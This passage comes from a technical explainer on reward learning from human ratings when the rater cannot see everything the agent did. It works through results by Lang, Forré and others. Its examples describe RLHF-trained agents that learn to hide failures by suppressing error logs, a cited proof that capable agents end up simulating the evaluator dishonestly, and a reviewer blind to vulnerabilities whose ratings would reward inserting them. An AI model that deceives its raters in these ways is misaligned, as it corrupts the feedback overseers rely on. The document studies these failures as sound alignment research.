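A plausible explanation for both CUDA results is that training favoured small rewards. When many reward functions fit equally well, gradient descent that starts from zero tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squares. Lang and colleagues used a variant called Adam, which follows this rule only roughly. Taking k = 0.5, the smallest rewards that fit the choices are approximately these:

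| State | First CUDA setting: true | Smallest fit | Second CUDA setting: true | Smallest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 0 | −3.2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Visible failure | −5 | −6.4 | −5 | −7.0 |
| Hidden failure | −6 | −5.5 | −6 | −8.1 |
| CUDA success, either kind | 10 | 8.6 | 10 | 8.0 |

In the first setting, the human thinks a driver-only log is equally likely to come from an honest stop or a hidden failure. The smallest fit attributes the log's low rating partly to the end state and partly to the hidden failure, and it gives the hidden failure a slightly higher reward than the visible one, so the agent hides errors. In the second setting, the human is 90% sure of a hidden failure, so the fit attributes most of the low rating to that state, and stopping becomes the best policy. Lang and colleagues observed these same policies. With k = 0.9, however, the smallest fit would have selected ordinary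 logging in the first setting. The result therefore depends on a belief about successful installations that has no effect on the human's ratings.

### When correcting for the belief makes things worse

A learner that knows B can end up with a worse policy than one that ignores it. Lang and colleagues show this with three actions. Actions a and b produce the same log, and c produces a different one. Suppose a and b are both worth 1, c is worth 5, and the human considers a and b equally likely to have produced the shared log. The human can't tell a from b but still values their log correctly, because both actions are worth 1. A naive learner, which ignores B, therefore infers the correct returns and picks c.

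The belief-aware learner can infer only that a and b are worth 1 on average. Returns of 11 for a, −9 for b and 5 for c fit every choice the human makes, and a learner that adopts them picks a, which loses 4. Naive learning has an unintended advantage here because it gives trajectories with the same log the same return. This is a mistake when the agent can hide failures, but it prevents the learner from fitting differences that no human expressed.

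The example doesn't show that ignoring the belief is safer in general. The correct returns also fit the choices, and a belief-aware learner that preferred small rewards would have found that a and b are equal and picked c. The result depends on how the learner chooses among the return functions that fit. Lang and colleagues leave open which learning algorithms would choose safely.

### When the learner doesn't know what the human saw

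So far the learner has known which logs the human compared. If logs are partly random and nobody records them, it has only the averaged choice rates described earlier:

P(ξ ≻ ξ′) = Σ P(o | ξ) · P(o′ | ξ′) · P(o ≻ o′), summed over all pairs of logs o and o′

The learner can still use cross-entropy if it averages its own predictions in the same way. To recover the returns, it has to undo the averaging over logs and then the averaging over the human's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem C.9 that it can do this if the ambiguity is zero and the table of probabilities P(o | ξ) preserves all the information about the log-by-log choice rates. The table always does so when each trajectory has a fixed log, so in that case merged logs can prevent recovery only when the learner undoes the averaging over beliefs.

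With pure noise, both steps can succeed. In the earlier example, where the log names the correct one of two trajectories, a and b, two-thirds of the time, the first step gave observation returns of 0 and 1. For the second step, the learner inverts the belief matrix. The matrix has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the inverse by the observation returns gives

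a: 2 · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1

b: −1 · 0 + 2 · 1 = 2

which are the true values. The kernel of B contains only zero, because no log is ever equally good evidence for both trajectories.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and undoing the averages magnifies sampling errors. If the trainers measured a choice rate of 58.7% for b over a instead of the true 57.7%, they would infer a rate between the logs of 76.1% instead of 73.1%, and a gap between the trajectories of about 3.5 instead of 3. Reducing the standard error of the measured rate to one percentage point takes about 2,400 comparisons of this one pair.

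### Choosing cautiously among the returns that fit

When more than one return function still fits the feedback, the trainers can look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most reward learning methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. For a policy, the loss under a given reward is the gap between its value and the best policy's. They use the worst case instead of an average because the feedback can't be used to tell how likely each member is.

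The method needs some limit on what the human might value. In the CUDA task, the returns that fit the choices are unbounded in both ambiguous directions, so every policy could be arbitrarily bad. Lazzati and Metelli restrict each reward to lie between 0 and 1. Here, suppose instead that the trainers fix the return of a visible failure after the driver at −4 and know that every return lies between −10 and 15. With p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 1/3, the largest possible losses are as follows.

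| After installing the driver | k = 0.9 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| CUDA, errors suppressed | 14.2 | 4.7 |
| CUDA, ordinary logging | 11.7 | 21.2 |

If k = 0.9, the cautious choice is ordinary logging, which is truly best, but if k = 0.1, it is to suppress errors. When k = 0.1, the human attributes most successes to suppressed errors, so we can infer the value of those successes fairly precisely from the ratings, but the value of successes without suppressed errors remains uncertain. The worst-case rule avoids policies whose value is uncertain given the feedback, so it avoids the honest policy of ordinary logging.

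Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback. If the agent must choose one of these policies outright, this loss is 11.7 in the first case and 4.7 in the second. Trainers could use this figure to decide whether the feedback is good enough to act on, even when they don't trust the policy the rule selects.

Trainers who are willing to put probabilities on the possible rewards can be less extreme. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace an uncertain reward R with the single number

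R̃ = −α · ln E[ exp(−R/α) ]

where E is the average over the possible rewards. A large α gives roughly the plain average, and an α near zero gives the worst case. Suppose the trainers think that a success with suppressed errors could be worth 2, 11 or 20, with equal probability. The formula gives 10.5 for α = 50, 6.6 for α = 5 and 2.5 for α = 0.5. With k = 0.9, the corresponding values for a success with ordinary logging are 12, 11 and 10, and at α = 5 the formula gives 10.9. The agent would therefore avoid gambling on suppressed errors.

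A common shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that this is exact when the uncertainty follows a bell curve. For the three values above and α = 0.5, the shortcut gives −43, far below the worst value the trainers considered possible.

Developers often estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. This may not reveal the kind of ambiguity found in the CUDA task. The models are all trained on the same choices, and if training also pushes them all towards small rewards, they will learn similar ones. In Lang and colleagues' first setting, all ten training runs led to an agent that hid its errors, so comparing the runs would have shown no disagreement about hiding them.

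## What goes wrong when the assumed belief is inaccurate

In the experiments above, the belief-aware learner used the simulated human's exact matrix B. Trainers who work with real people can only estimate B, and any error distorts the learned reward, because the learner models each rating as depending on both what the human believed and what they value.

### Misjudging trust in the NumPy task

The human values a log that ends after Python at 1 + 5d. We call d, the probability they give to a quiet success, their trust in the agent. The bonus is the 5 points that a quiet success adds. Suppose the learner assumes a trust of d̂ instead. It can still work out from the other logs that stopping is worth 1, so it solves

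1 + d̂ · (inferred bonus) = 1 + 5d

inferred bonus = 5 · d / d̂

If the true trust is 0.6 and the learner assumes 0.5, the inferred bonus is 6. The trainers could not detect the mistake from the data, because for any positive d̂ some set of state rewards fits the human's choices perfectly.

The default installation has a value of p · (1 + bonus), and the verbose installation has a value of p · (6 − r). The learner therefore wrongly prefers verbose logging when the inferred bonus is below 5 − r, which happens when

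d̂ / d > 5 / (5 − r)

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the learner chooses verbose logging if it assumes more than 1.25 times the true trust. For example, a learner that assumes 0.51 when the true trust is 0.4 picks an agent worth 2.5 instead of one worth 3. If the human minds the long report less, a smaller error changes the policy, but the loss, p · r, is also smaller.

Assuming too little trust inflates the bonus. At p = 0.5 this does no harm, because the default installation is already the best policy. At p = 0.1 the agent should stop after Python, which is worth 1, but the learner will attempt the default installation, worth only 0.6, if the true trust is more than 1.8 times the assumed level.

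Whether a rough estimate of the belief is better than none also depends on p. At p = 0.5 and r = 1, a belief-aware learner ends up with default or verbose logging no matter how wrong its estimate is, while a naive learner ends up with verbose logging or an agent that never tries. At p = 0.1, the naive learner always stops, which is correct, so only the belief-aware learner can go wrong.

### A general bound on the damage

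Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that small errors in B lead to proportionally small errors in the returns, provided that the correct B leaves no ambiguity. Suppose the learner uses B + Δ instead of B. It chooses the returns G̃ whose observation returns under the wrong matrix come as close as possible to the human's real ones. If the size of the error, ‖Δ‖, is at most some small number ρ, then

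‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(X, Y), where Q(X, Y) = XY · (12XY² + 1)

Here ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared returns, and ‖Δ‖ is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a list of numbers. Y is the largest factor by which B can stretch a return function that state rewards can produce, and X is 1 divided by the square of the smallest such factor.

The bound on the error in the returns also limits how suboptimal the learned policy can be. If ε is the right-hand side of the inequality, no trajectory's return is wrong by more than ε, so no policy's value is either. At worst, the learned policy's value is overestimated by ε and the best policy's value is underestimated by ε, so the learned policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one.

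The constant Q depends mostly on X, which becomes very large when B maps two very different return functions to almost the same observation returns. In the NumPy task, this happens when the human's trust is low. Y is 1 in both rows below.

| True trust d | X | Q | Largest error in d that the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.3 | about 1,040 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 346 | about 1.4 million | 0.0005 |

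The last column comes from a second condition in the theorem, which requires ρ to be at most √(Y² + 1/(2X)) − Y. At a trust of 0.1, the theorem gives no guarantee unless the trainers know the human's belief to within 0.05 percentage points.

Even at a trust of 0.5, the bound is too loose to use. If the learner assumes 0.51, it infers a bonus of 4.9 instead of 5. With r = 1, the theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 117, although all returns in the task lie between −1 and 6. The useful part of the result is the proportionality, which rules out a sudden jump in the inferred returns when the error in B is small enough.

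Lang and colleagues give a tighter bound for cases where B is square and invertible. The earlier example, in which a log shows the correct one of two trajectories two-thirds of the time, is such a case. If the learner assumes that the human believes this log with probability 0.7 instead of 2/3, it infers a gap of 2.5 between the trajectories' returns instead of 3. The error in the returns has size 0.35, which is below the tighter bound of 2.7. Neither bound applies in the CUDA task, because the returns remain ambiguous even when B is exactly right.

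Dandekar and colleagues prove a similar-looking bound for a different mistake. Their bound limits the error in the final policy according to how far the rater's beliefs about the agent's capabilities are from an ideal set of beliefs. In Lang and colleagues' theorem, the rater can believe anything, and the mistake is the difference between the rater's actual beliefs and the learner's estimate of them.

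### Choices don't reveal the belief and the values together

A natural idea is to let the learner estimate d from the comparisons, along with the rewards. This fails because the human's choices depend only on the product of trust and bonus. A human with a trust of 0.5 and a bonus of 5 values the log that ends after Python at 1 + 2.5. So does one with a trust of 0.25 and a bonus of 10. If they agree about everything else, they make the same choices with the same probabilities in every comparison, although they may want different agents. With r = 1:

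| Trust | Bonus | Best policy at p = 0.12 | Best policy at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | Default installation | Default installation |
| 0.5 | 5 | Stop after Python | Default installation |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | Stop after Python | Verbose installation |

The choices do set a minimum. Trust can't exceed 1, so the bonus must be at least 2.5.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much broader result of this kind. It describes a person by a reward function and a **planner**, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. Even an observer who knows the person's behaviour perfectly can't work out from it which reward function and planner the person has. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour,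 if only because a planner can ignore the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such strange ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and happens to act this way, or that they perfectly maximise a reward for doing exactly what they did. An explanation in which the person has the opposite values and always tries to do badly is about as simple as the sensible one. The sigmoid model has the same problem, since changing the sign of β and of every return leaves the choice probabilities the same. We rule this out by assuming that β is positive, but no comparison could confirm that assumption.

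The uncertainty in the NumPy task is much narrower because only d is unknown. We have assumed that the human follows the sigmoid rule, averages over the possibilities and never believes in impossible trajectories. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that can't be deduced from behaviour "normative", and conclude that any method for inferring values needs some of them.

Under those assumptions, several kinds of extra data would separate trust from bonus. For example, the trainers could show the human some runs in full. If the human sees that NumPy was quietly installed, trust no longer matters, so comparing that run with an honest stop gives the bonus directly. Trust is then 2.5 divided by the bonus.

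The trainers could also change the human's belief by a known amount. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and the trainers then tell the human that a new version of the installer succeeds 90% of the time. For a Bayesian human, the odds of a quiet success against an honest stop rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Trust rises from 0.5 to 0.64 for the human with a bonus of 5, and from 0.25 to 0.375 for the human with a bonus of 10. The log is now worth 3.2 more than stopping to the first human and 3.75 more to the second, so their choices differ. This only works if the human believes the trainers, updates correctly and doesn't change their mind about how the agent behaves.

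### Measuring what a rater believes

The easiest way for trainers to learn what a rater believes is to show them the log and ask how likely it is that the agent installed NumPy. But the answer has to be fairly precise. If a rater's trust is 0.15 and they round it to 0.2, they overstate it by a third, which is enough to make the learner choose verbose logging at r = 1.

People may also answer without having held a belief beforehand. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions about opinions they didn't hold, or made up preferences on the spot from contextual cues. Their paper is about preferences, but a question about an unseen installation seems to have the same problem. The question might even create the belief by drawing the rater's attention to a possibility they hadn't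 considered.

A rater's sincere and accurate answer can still be the wrong number to put into B. For example, a cautious rater might think a quiet success has probability 0.5 but give it only half that weight when comparing logs, because they dislike uncertainty. They then choose as if they averaged with a trust of 0.25. A learner that uses the stated 0.5 infers a bonus of 2.5 instead of 5 and chooses verbose logging.

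Trainers could also check the assumed belief against known trajectories, since they usually have a full record of what the agent did. They could count how often a log that ends after Python came from a quiet success. A well-calibrated rater's belief would match this frequency, but real raters may not be well calibrated. If 80% of these logs came from quiet successes and the rater's trust is 0.5, using the frequency as the belief overstates trust by a factor of 1.6.

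It is better to use the known trajectories to find out how much weight the rater's choices give to a quiet success. The trainers first ask the rater to compare two runs shown in full, one with a quiet success and one that stopped after Python. They then replace the first run with a bare log that ends after Python. With β = 0.2, the rater prefers the quiet success 73.1% of the time and the bare log 62.2% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 1 and 0.5, and their ratio is the trust:

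d = ln(0.622/0.378) / ln(0.731/0.269) = 0.5

The trainers don't need to know β, because it cancels. For the cautious rater, this method would correctly give 0.25. But it needs a lot of data, since even with 400 comparisons of each kind, the standard error of the estimated trust is about 0.12. Seeing full runs may also teach the rater what the agent usually does, which would change the belief the trainers are trying to measure.

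Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people who control a machine but have a mistaken belief about how it responds. Their method infers this belief from the person's behaviour in tasks where the goal is already known. It assumes that the person acts nearly optimally given their belief, and finds the belief that makes their actions most likely. It can then use that belief and the person's actions in new tasks to infer their goals.

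A single training task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs about the dynamics, because a learner could explain any action by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals, and sometimes also assumed that the person's beliefs were close to the real dynamics. In a simulated grid world, their method learned the right rewards, while the standard method, which assumed that the person understood the real dynamics, did not. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first, which they connect to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

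In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. They crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that their actions suited a slower version of the game. When a program used this inference to translate their actions into ones that would have the effect they expected, they succeeded more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

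Trainers could adapt this to hidden agent behaviour by temporarily giving raters a goal, for example by paying them for each log they pick that came from a run where NumPy was installed. If the raters care only about the money, a success report is worth the full payment, an error message is worth nothing, and a log that ends after Python is worth d times the payment. The same ratio of log-odds then gives d. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using tasks with known rewards to train a program that infers rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the person.

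These methods are practical when a few numbers describe the belief, but a real agent's log might be compatible with thousands of trajectories. The belief models that Reddy and colleagues fitted in their continuous tasks had at most seven parameters. Lang and Forré avoid having to measure the belief exactly by using a covering model, which only has to be flexible enough to include the true belief model.

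A measured belief can also go out of date. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) finds this for an algorithm that advises a person who is learning from experience. If trust falls from 0.5 to 0.3 after the trainers measure it, the inferred bonus drops to 3 and the learner switches to verbose logging.

### Raters who do not follow the sigmoid rule

The choice rule can be wrong even when the assumed belief is accurate. To follow the sigmoid rule exactly, a rater would have to know the exact observation return of each log and make errors only when choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a similar objection to using this rule for people who are still learning, because they would need perfect estimates of the values they are supposed to be learning.

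An error in the choice rule can also distort the measured belief. Suppose a rater with a trust of 0.5 is more decisive than before, with β = 1, but answers 10% of questions at random, the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. The rater prefers the fully shown quiet success to stopping 94.4% of the time, and prefers the bare log to stopping 88.2% of the time. The ratio of the log-odds is now 0.71 instead of 0.5, because random answers reduce the log-odds by a larger proportion when the difference in value is larger.

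*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much such errors matter in general for learners that infer rewards from demonstrations. It first shows that when the person can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model of the person can be almost perfect in every state and for every possible reward, yet still lead the learner to an extremely wrong reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves as the model predicts, except in a tiny range around the exact actions in the data. This exception barely affects the model's overall accuracy, but it covers every action the learner sees.

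Real people are unlikely to be wrong in such an inconvenient way. Hong and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

(2/c) · (the average divergence between the real and the assumed choice probabilities)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. The number c is positive if the logarithm of each choice probability is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

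When logs are compared in the NumPy task, the curvature with respect to the value of a quiet success is proportional to d². So when trust is low, c is close to zero and the bound is weak, for the same reason that X was large in Lang and colleagues' theorem. Hong and colleagues likewise assume that perfect knowledge of the person would be enough to identify the reward.

They then tested the relationship with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander. They started with a model of a nearly optimal player and gradually mixed in a model trained to imitate the real players. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model became more realistic, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible inferred reward.

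Large errors can seriously harm reward learning. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew which bias a simulated person had with learners that always assumed the standard sigmoid-type model. Wrongly assuming this model did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner using the standard model would infer that the distant reward can't be much better, because otherwise the person would have gone there.

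*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions that determine which errors several common models of behaviour can tolerate. It concludes that removing all ambiguity and misspecification is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Raters who differ from one another

Trainers normally pool comparisons from many people. Suppose half the raters have a trust of 0.1 and half have a trust of 0.9, and all have a bonus of 5 and β = 1. They value the log that ends after Python at 1.5 and 5.5 respectively, for an average of 3.5. Overall, they choose this log over a successful verbose installation worth 5 in 32.6% of comparisons, which implies that the log is worth 4.3. They choose it over a NumPy error after Python, worth 0, in 90.7% of comparisons, which implies that it is worth 2.3. No single value fits both rates, so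 even a learner that uses the correct average trust of 0.5 for every rater can't fit the pooled choices.

Adding more comparisons from the same mixture doesn't help, because the result depends on which pairs the trainers happen to include. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the more general point that a score fitted to pooled preferences reflects an aggregation rule, not a neutral human preference. The trainers choose that rule implicitly when they decide how to sample comparisons and which loss to use. Discarding unreliable raters can also change the result. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

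If the trainers don't record who made each choice, they may not be able to separate the groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix of preferences among raters, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed.

When trainers know who made each choice, they can fit a model for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that learns a small set of shared reward functions and each person's weights for combining them. This method would learn different rewards for the trusting and distrustful NumPy raters, even though they want the same thing and differ only in what they think happened.

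If the trainers have good reason to think that the raters share the same values, they can learn from the raters' disagreement. The distrustful raters value the log at 0.5 more than stopping, and the trusting raters value it at 4.5 more, so the trusting raters' trust must be nine times as high. Since trust can't exceed 1, the bonus must be at least 4.5. The trainers can therefore conclude that the default installation is better than the verbose one at r = 1 without measuring anyone's belief.

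## Modelling beliefs about features instead of whole trajectories

The belief matrix for the CUDA task has only eight columns, one for each trajectory. But an agent that chooses between ten commands at each of fifty steps has 10⁵⁰ possible command sequences, and nobody who reads its log assigns a probability to each one. They are more likely to form a few impressions, such as that the program probably works and that the code is messy. Lang and Forré therefore describe the human's belief in terms of **features**, the properties of a trajectory that matter to the human. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* suggests simplifying the learner's own beliefs in a similar way, by sorting users' raw text into a few semantic categories.

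Lang and Forré's belief model has four parts:

1. The **feature set** F lists the properties, such as "the code works" or "the code has a security vulnerability".
2. The **ontology** f gives the true strength of every feature in every trajectory. We write f(ξ) for the list of strengths in ξ.
3. The **feature belief function** f_obs gives the strengths that the human perceives after seeing o, which we write as f_obs(o).
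4. The set V contains the **admissible rewards**, those that the human might conceivably have. A reward R now attaches one number to each feature.

A strength can be a count or a degree. For a property that is either present or absent, the true strength is 1 or 0, and the perceived strength can be the probability the human assigns to the property being present.

To get a return, we multiply each strength by the reward for that feature and add up the results:

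return: G(ξ) = f(ξ) · R

observation return: f_obs(o) · R

Suppose people who judge videos of a robot hand value a grasped ball at 10. If the hand is only in front of the ball but they are 80% sure the ball is grasped, the true return is 0 and the observation return is 8. Both formulas use the same R, so in this model the whole error comes from what the people perceived, not from what they value.

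### A human who sees everything and misjudges it

The feature model also covers people who have the complete record but lack the skill to judge it. Suppose a mathematician values a valid proof at 10 and clear writing at 2, and reads a clearly written proof with a subtle gap. The true strengths are 0 for validity and 1 for clarity. If the mathematician is 90% sure the proof is valid, the observation return is 11, but the true return is 2.

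Trajectory beliefs are a poor model of this case. The mathematician knows which text they read, so their row of the belief matrix would put probability 1 on the right trajectory, and the model would predict a correct rating. To explain the 11, we would have to suppose they believe they read some other text. Several earlier belief models that Dandekar and colleagues review don't fit either, because they concern false beliefs about how the environment responds to actions.

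### Trajectory beliefs as a special case

Lang and Forré show in their Example 2.4 that the feature model includes the trajectory model. Let each state be a feature, and let its true strength be the number of times the agent visits it. Then f(ξ) · R adds up the state rewards along the trajectory, as before. The perceived strength is the number of visits the human expects:

f_obs(o) = Σ b(ξ|o) · f(ξ), summed over all trajectories ξ

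We already used these expected visits to compute the observation return of the driver-only CUDA log.

We could also treat each trajectory as its own feature, with strength 1 in that trajectory and 0 in all others. The perceived strengths are then the probabilities b(ξ|o), and the "reward" for each feature is the return of its trajectory. Here V has to exclude returns that no set of state rewards could produce. Both versions give the same observation returns, but for each log the first needs one number per state and the second needs one per trajectory.

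### What the ratings leave open

Suppose the trainers know F, f, f_obs and V, as well as the exact observation return of every o. Let Γ map rewards to returns, as before, and let Γ_obs map rewards to observation returns. With trajectory beliefs, Γ_obs = BΓ.

A reward R̃ fits the ratings if Γ_obs(R̃) = Γ_obs(R). Because Γ_obs is linear, this means that the difference R′ = R̃ − R satisfies Γ_obs(R′) = 0, so R′ lies in the kernel of Γ_obs. We take V to be a linear space, so R′ also lies in V. Replacing R with R̃ changes the returns by Γ(R′). Lang and Forré's Proposition 2.7 follows directly: the return functions that fit the ratings are exactly

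G + Γ(R′), for every R′ in ker Γ_obs ∩ V

The ambiguity is the set of all these changes Γ(R′). For trajectory beliefs with no restriction on the state rewards, it is the intersection of ker B and im Γ from the earlier theorem. There is no extra constant c because the trainers now have ratings instead of comparisons.

A belief model is **complete** if the ambiguity contains only zero, so that the ratings determine every return. The ratings may still not determine each feature's reward. If two features always occur together with equal strength, and the human always perceives them that way, the trainers can learn only the sum of their rewards, which is all they need to compute returns.

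### When true strengths are combinations of perceived ones

Theorem 2.11 gives a test for completeness. If every reward on F is admissible, the belief model is complete exactly when we can write the true strengths of every trajectory as a weighted sum of perceived strengths:

f(ξ) = Σ a(ξ, o) · f_obs(o), summed over observations o

The weights a(ξ, o) can be any numbers, including negative ones. In linear algebra terms, each f(ξ) must lie in the span of the lists f_obs(o).

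The condition is enough because multiplying both sides by R turns the left side into G(ξ) and each term on the right into a weight times an observation return, which the trainers know. They can therefore compute the return of any trajectory from the ratings, even if the human would misjudge that trajectory.

For the other direction, suppose the true strengths of some trajectory ξ lie outside the span. Split f(ξ) into a part inside the span and a part R′ at right angles to it. Since R′ is at right angles to every f_obs(o), adding it to the human's reward changes no rating. But it raises the return of ξ by R′ · R′, which is positive. The ratings are therefore compatible with at least two different returns for ξ, and the model is not complete. ∎

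If V excludes some rewards, the condition is still sufficient but no longer necessary, because R′ might not be admissible.

The theorem doesn't require the human to perceive any trajectory correctly. A reviewer who perceives every flaw at half its true strength passes the test just as a perfect reviewer does, as long as the learner knows about the halving. The number of trajectories doesn't matter either. With four features, four suitably chosen ratings can determine the return of any number of trajectories.

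### Four ratings of children's stories

Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator of children's stories, whose reward (−2, 2, 1, −1) the learner can recover from four ratings. Suppose these numbers are the values of violence, humour, a lesson and difficult words, and the evaluator perceives four stories as follows.

| Story | Violence | Humour | Lesson | Difficult words | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
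| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Each row is an equation for the unknown rewards. Adding the ratings of A, B and C and subtracting D's rating gives three times the reward for humour, so the reward for humour is (3 + 0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2. The rows then give rewards of 1 for a lesson, −2 for violence and −1 for difficult words.

Suppose that story A contains a violent scene that the evaluator skimmed past. Its true strengths are (1, 1, 1, 0) and its true return is 1, but the evaluator gave it a 3. A naive learner would use the true strengths in the first equation and get the reward (−3, 3, 3, −2). This reward fits all four ratings perfectly, but it makes story A as good as a story with only humour. If the evaluator had read both stories carefully, they would value story A at 1 and the other at 2.

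A belief-aware learner uses the perceived strengths and gets the right reward. It can also calculate the true return of A directly from the ratings, because

(1, 1, 1, 0) = ⅔ · A + ⅔ · B − ⅓ · C + ⅓ · D

where each letter stands for the perceived strengths of that story. Applying the same weights to the ratings gives 2 + 0 − ⅓ − ⅔ = 1.

### A code reviewer who never sees the vulnerability

In Lang and Forré's code-review example, the reviewer never detects a certain kind of flaw. Suppose the reviewer values working code at 5, readable code at 1 and a security vulnerability at −10.

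| Program | True strengths (works, readable, vulnerable) | Perceived strengths | True return | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | −4 | 6 |

The last perceived strength is always 0, so no rating depends on the reward for a vulnerability. The reward (5, 1, 10) fits the ratings as well as the true one, and an agent trained on it would put a vulnerability in every program. A learner that picks the fitting reward closest to zero would choose (5, 1, 0), which is better but still gives the agent no reason to avoid vulnerabilities. More ratings of similar programs wouldn't help, because the true strengths of program 3 lie outside the span of the strengths the reviewer perceives.

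Training the agent directly on the reviewer's feedback would not solve this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that predicts whether code is correct and an evaluator who can't observe the answer, so gives feedback based on their best guess. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. Belief-aware learning also depends on the reviewer making systematic mistakes, but it uses them to work out what the reviewer values.

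One extra program is enough to fix the example. Suppose program 4 works and is readable, but contains a password in plain text, which the reviewer notices. The perceived strengths are (1, 1, 1) and the rating is −4. The learner solves 5 + 1 + x = −4, which gives a vulnerability a value of −10. The perceived strengths of program 4 equal the true strengths of program 3, so the learner can also assign program 3 its true value of −4, although the reviewer still rates it 6.

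The repair assumes that the two vulnerabilities are instances of the same feature. A reviewer might reasonably think a plain-text password is worse than an obscure flaw that few attackers could find. In that case F should contain both as separate features, and the trainers learn nothing about the obscure flaw from program 4. They can't tell from the ratings whether the reviewer sees the two as different, because the reviewer has never knowingly rated an obscure flaw.

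The reviewer also has to see the flaw fairly clearly. If they give it a strength of only 0.2, any error in the rating causes an error five times as large in the inferred value of a vulnerability, just as low trust magnifies errors in the NumPy task.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested a similar repair with robots that learn from demonstrations. In one example, a person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and passing a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't attending to it. Programs 1 and 3 present the same problem, because equal ratings could mean that the reviewer missed the vulnerability or that they noticed it and didn't mind.

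Like Lang and Forré, Merker and colleagues use a reward that is linear in features. They give each feature its own β for how carefully the person attended to it. If that β is close to zero, the demonstrations fit any weight on that feature. Their method finds features that vary widely between demonstrations and compares the variation with simulations in which an agent did or did not optimise for each feature. It also uses a language model to generate a prior over which features are likely to matter. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, the method recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passive data collection.

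The robot's question gets the person to take the laptop into account. A trainer could do the same by telling the code reviewer to look for vulnerabilities, but this works only if the reviewer can find one. If they can't, the trainer has to supply an easier case, such as program 4.

### How the choice of features can remove ambiguity

The CUDA task has two ambiguous directions when each state has its own reward. Suppose we describe it with four features instead: the driver is installed, CUDA is installed, CUDA failed, and the agent concealed a failure. With r = 1, feature rewards of 1, 10, −5 and −1 reproduce all eight returns. With h = 1/3, the perceived strengths are as follows.

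| Log | Driver | CUDA | Failure | Concealment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2 |
| CUDA error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| driver success | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| driver success, CUDA error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| driver success, CUDA success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

These ratings determine the value of every feature. The log with only a CUDA error gives −5 for a failure, and the log with both the driver and an error then gives 1 for the driver. A success gives 10 for CUDA. The empty log gives ⅓ · (−5 + x) = −2, where x is the value of concealment, so x = −1. The belief model is complete, and a learner that uses it would correctly avoid suppressing errors.

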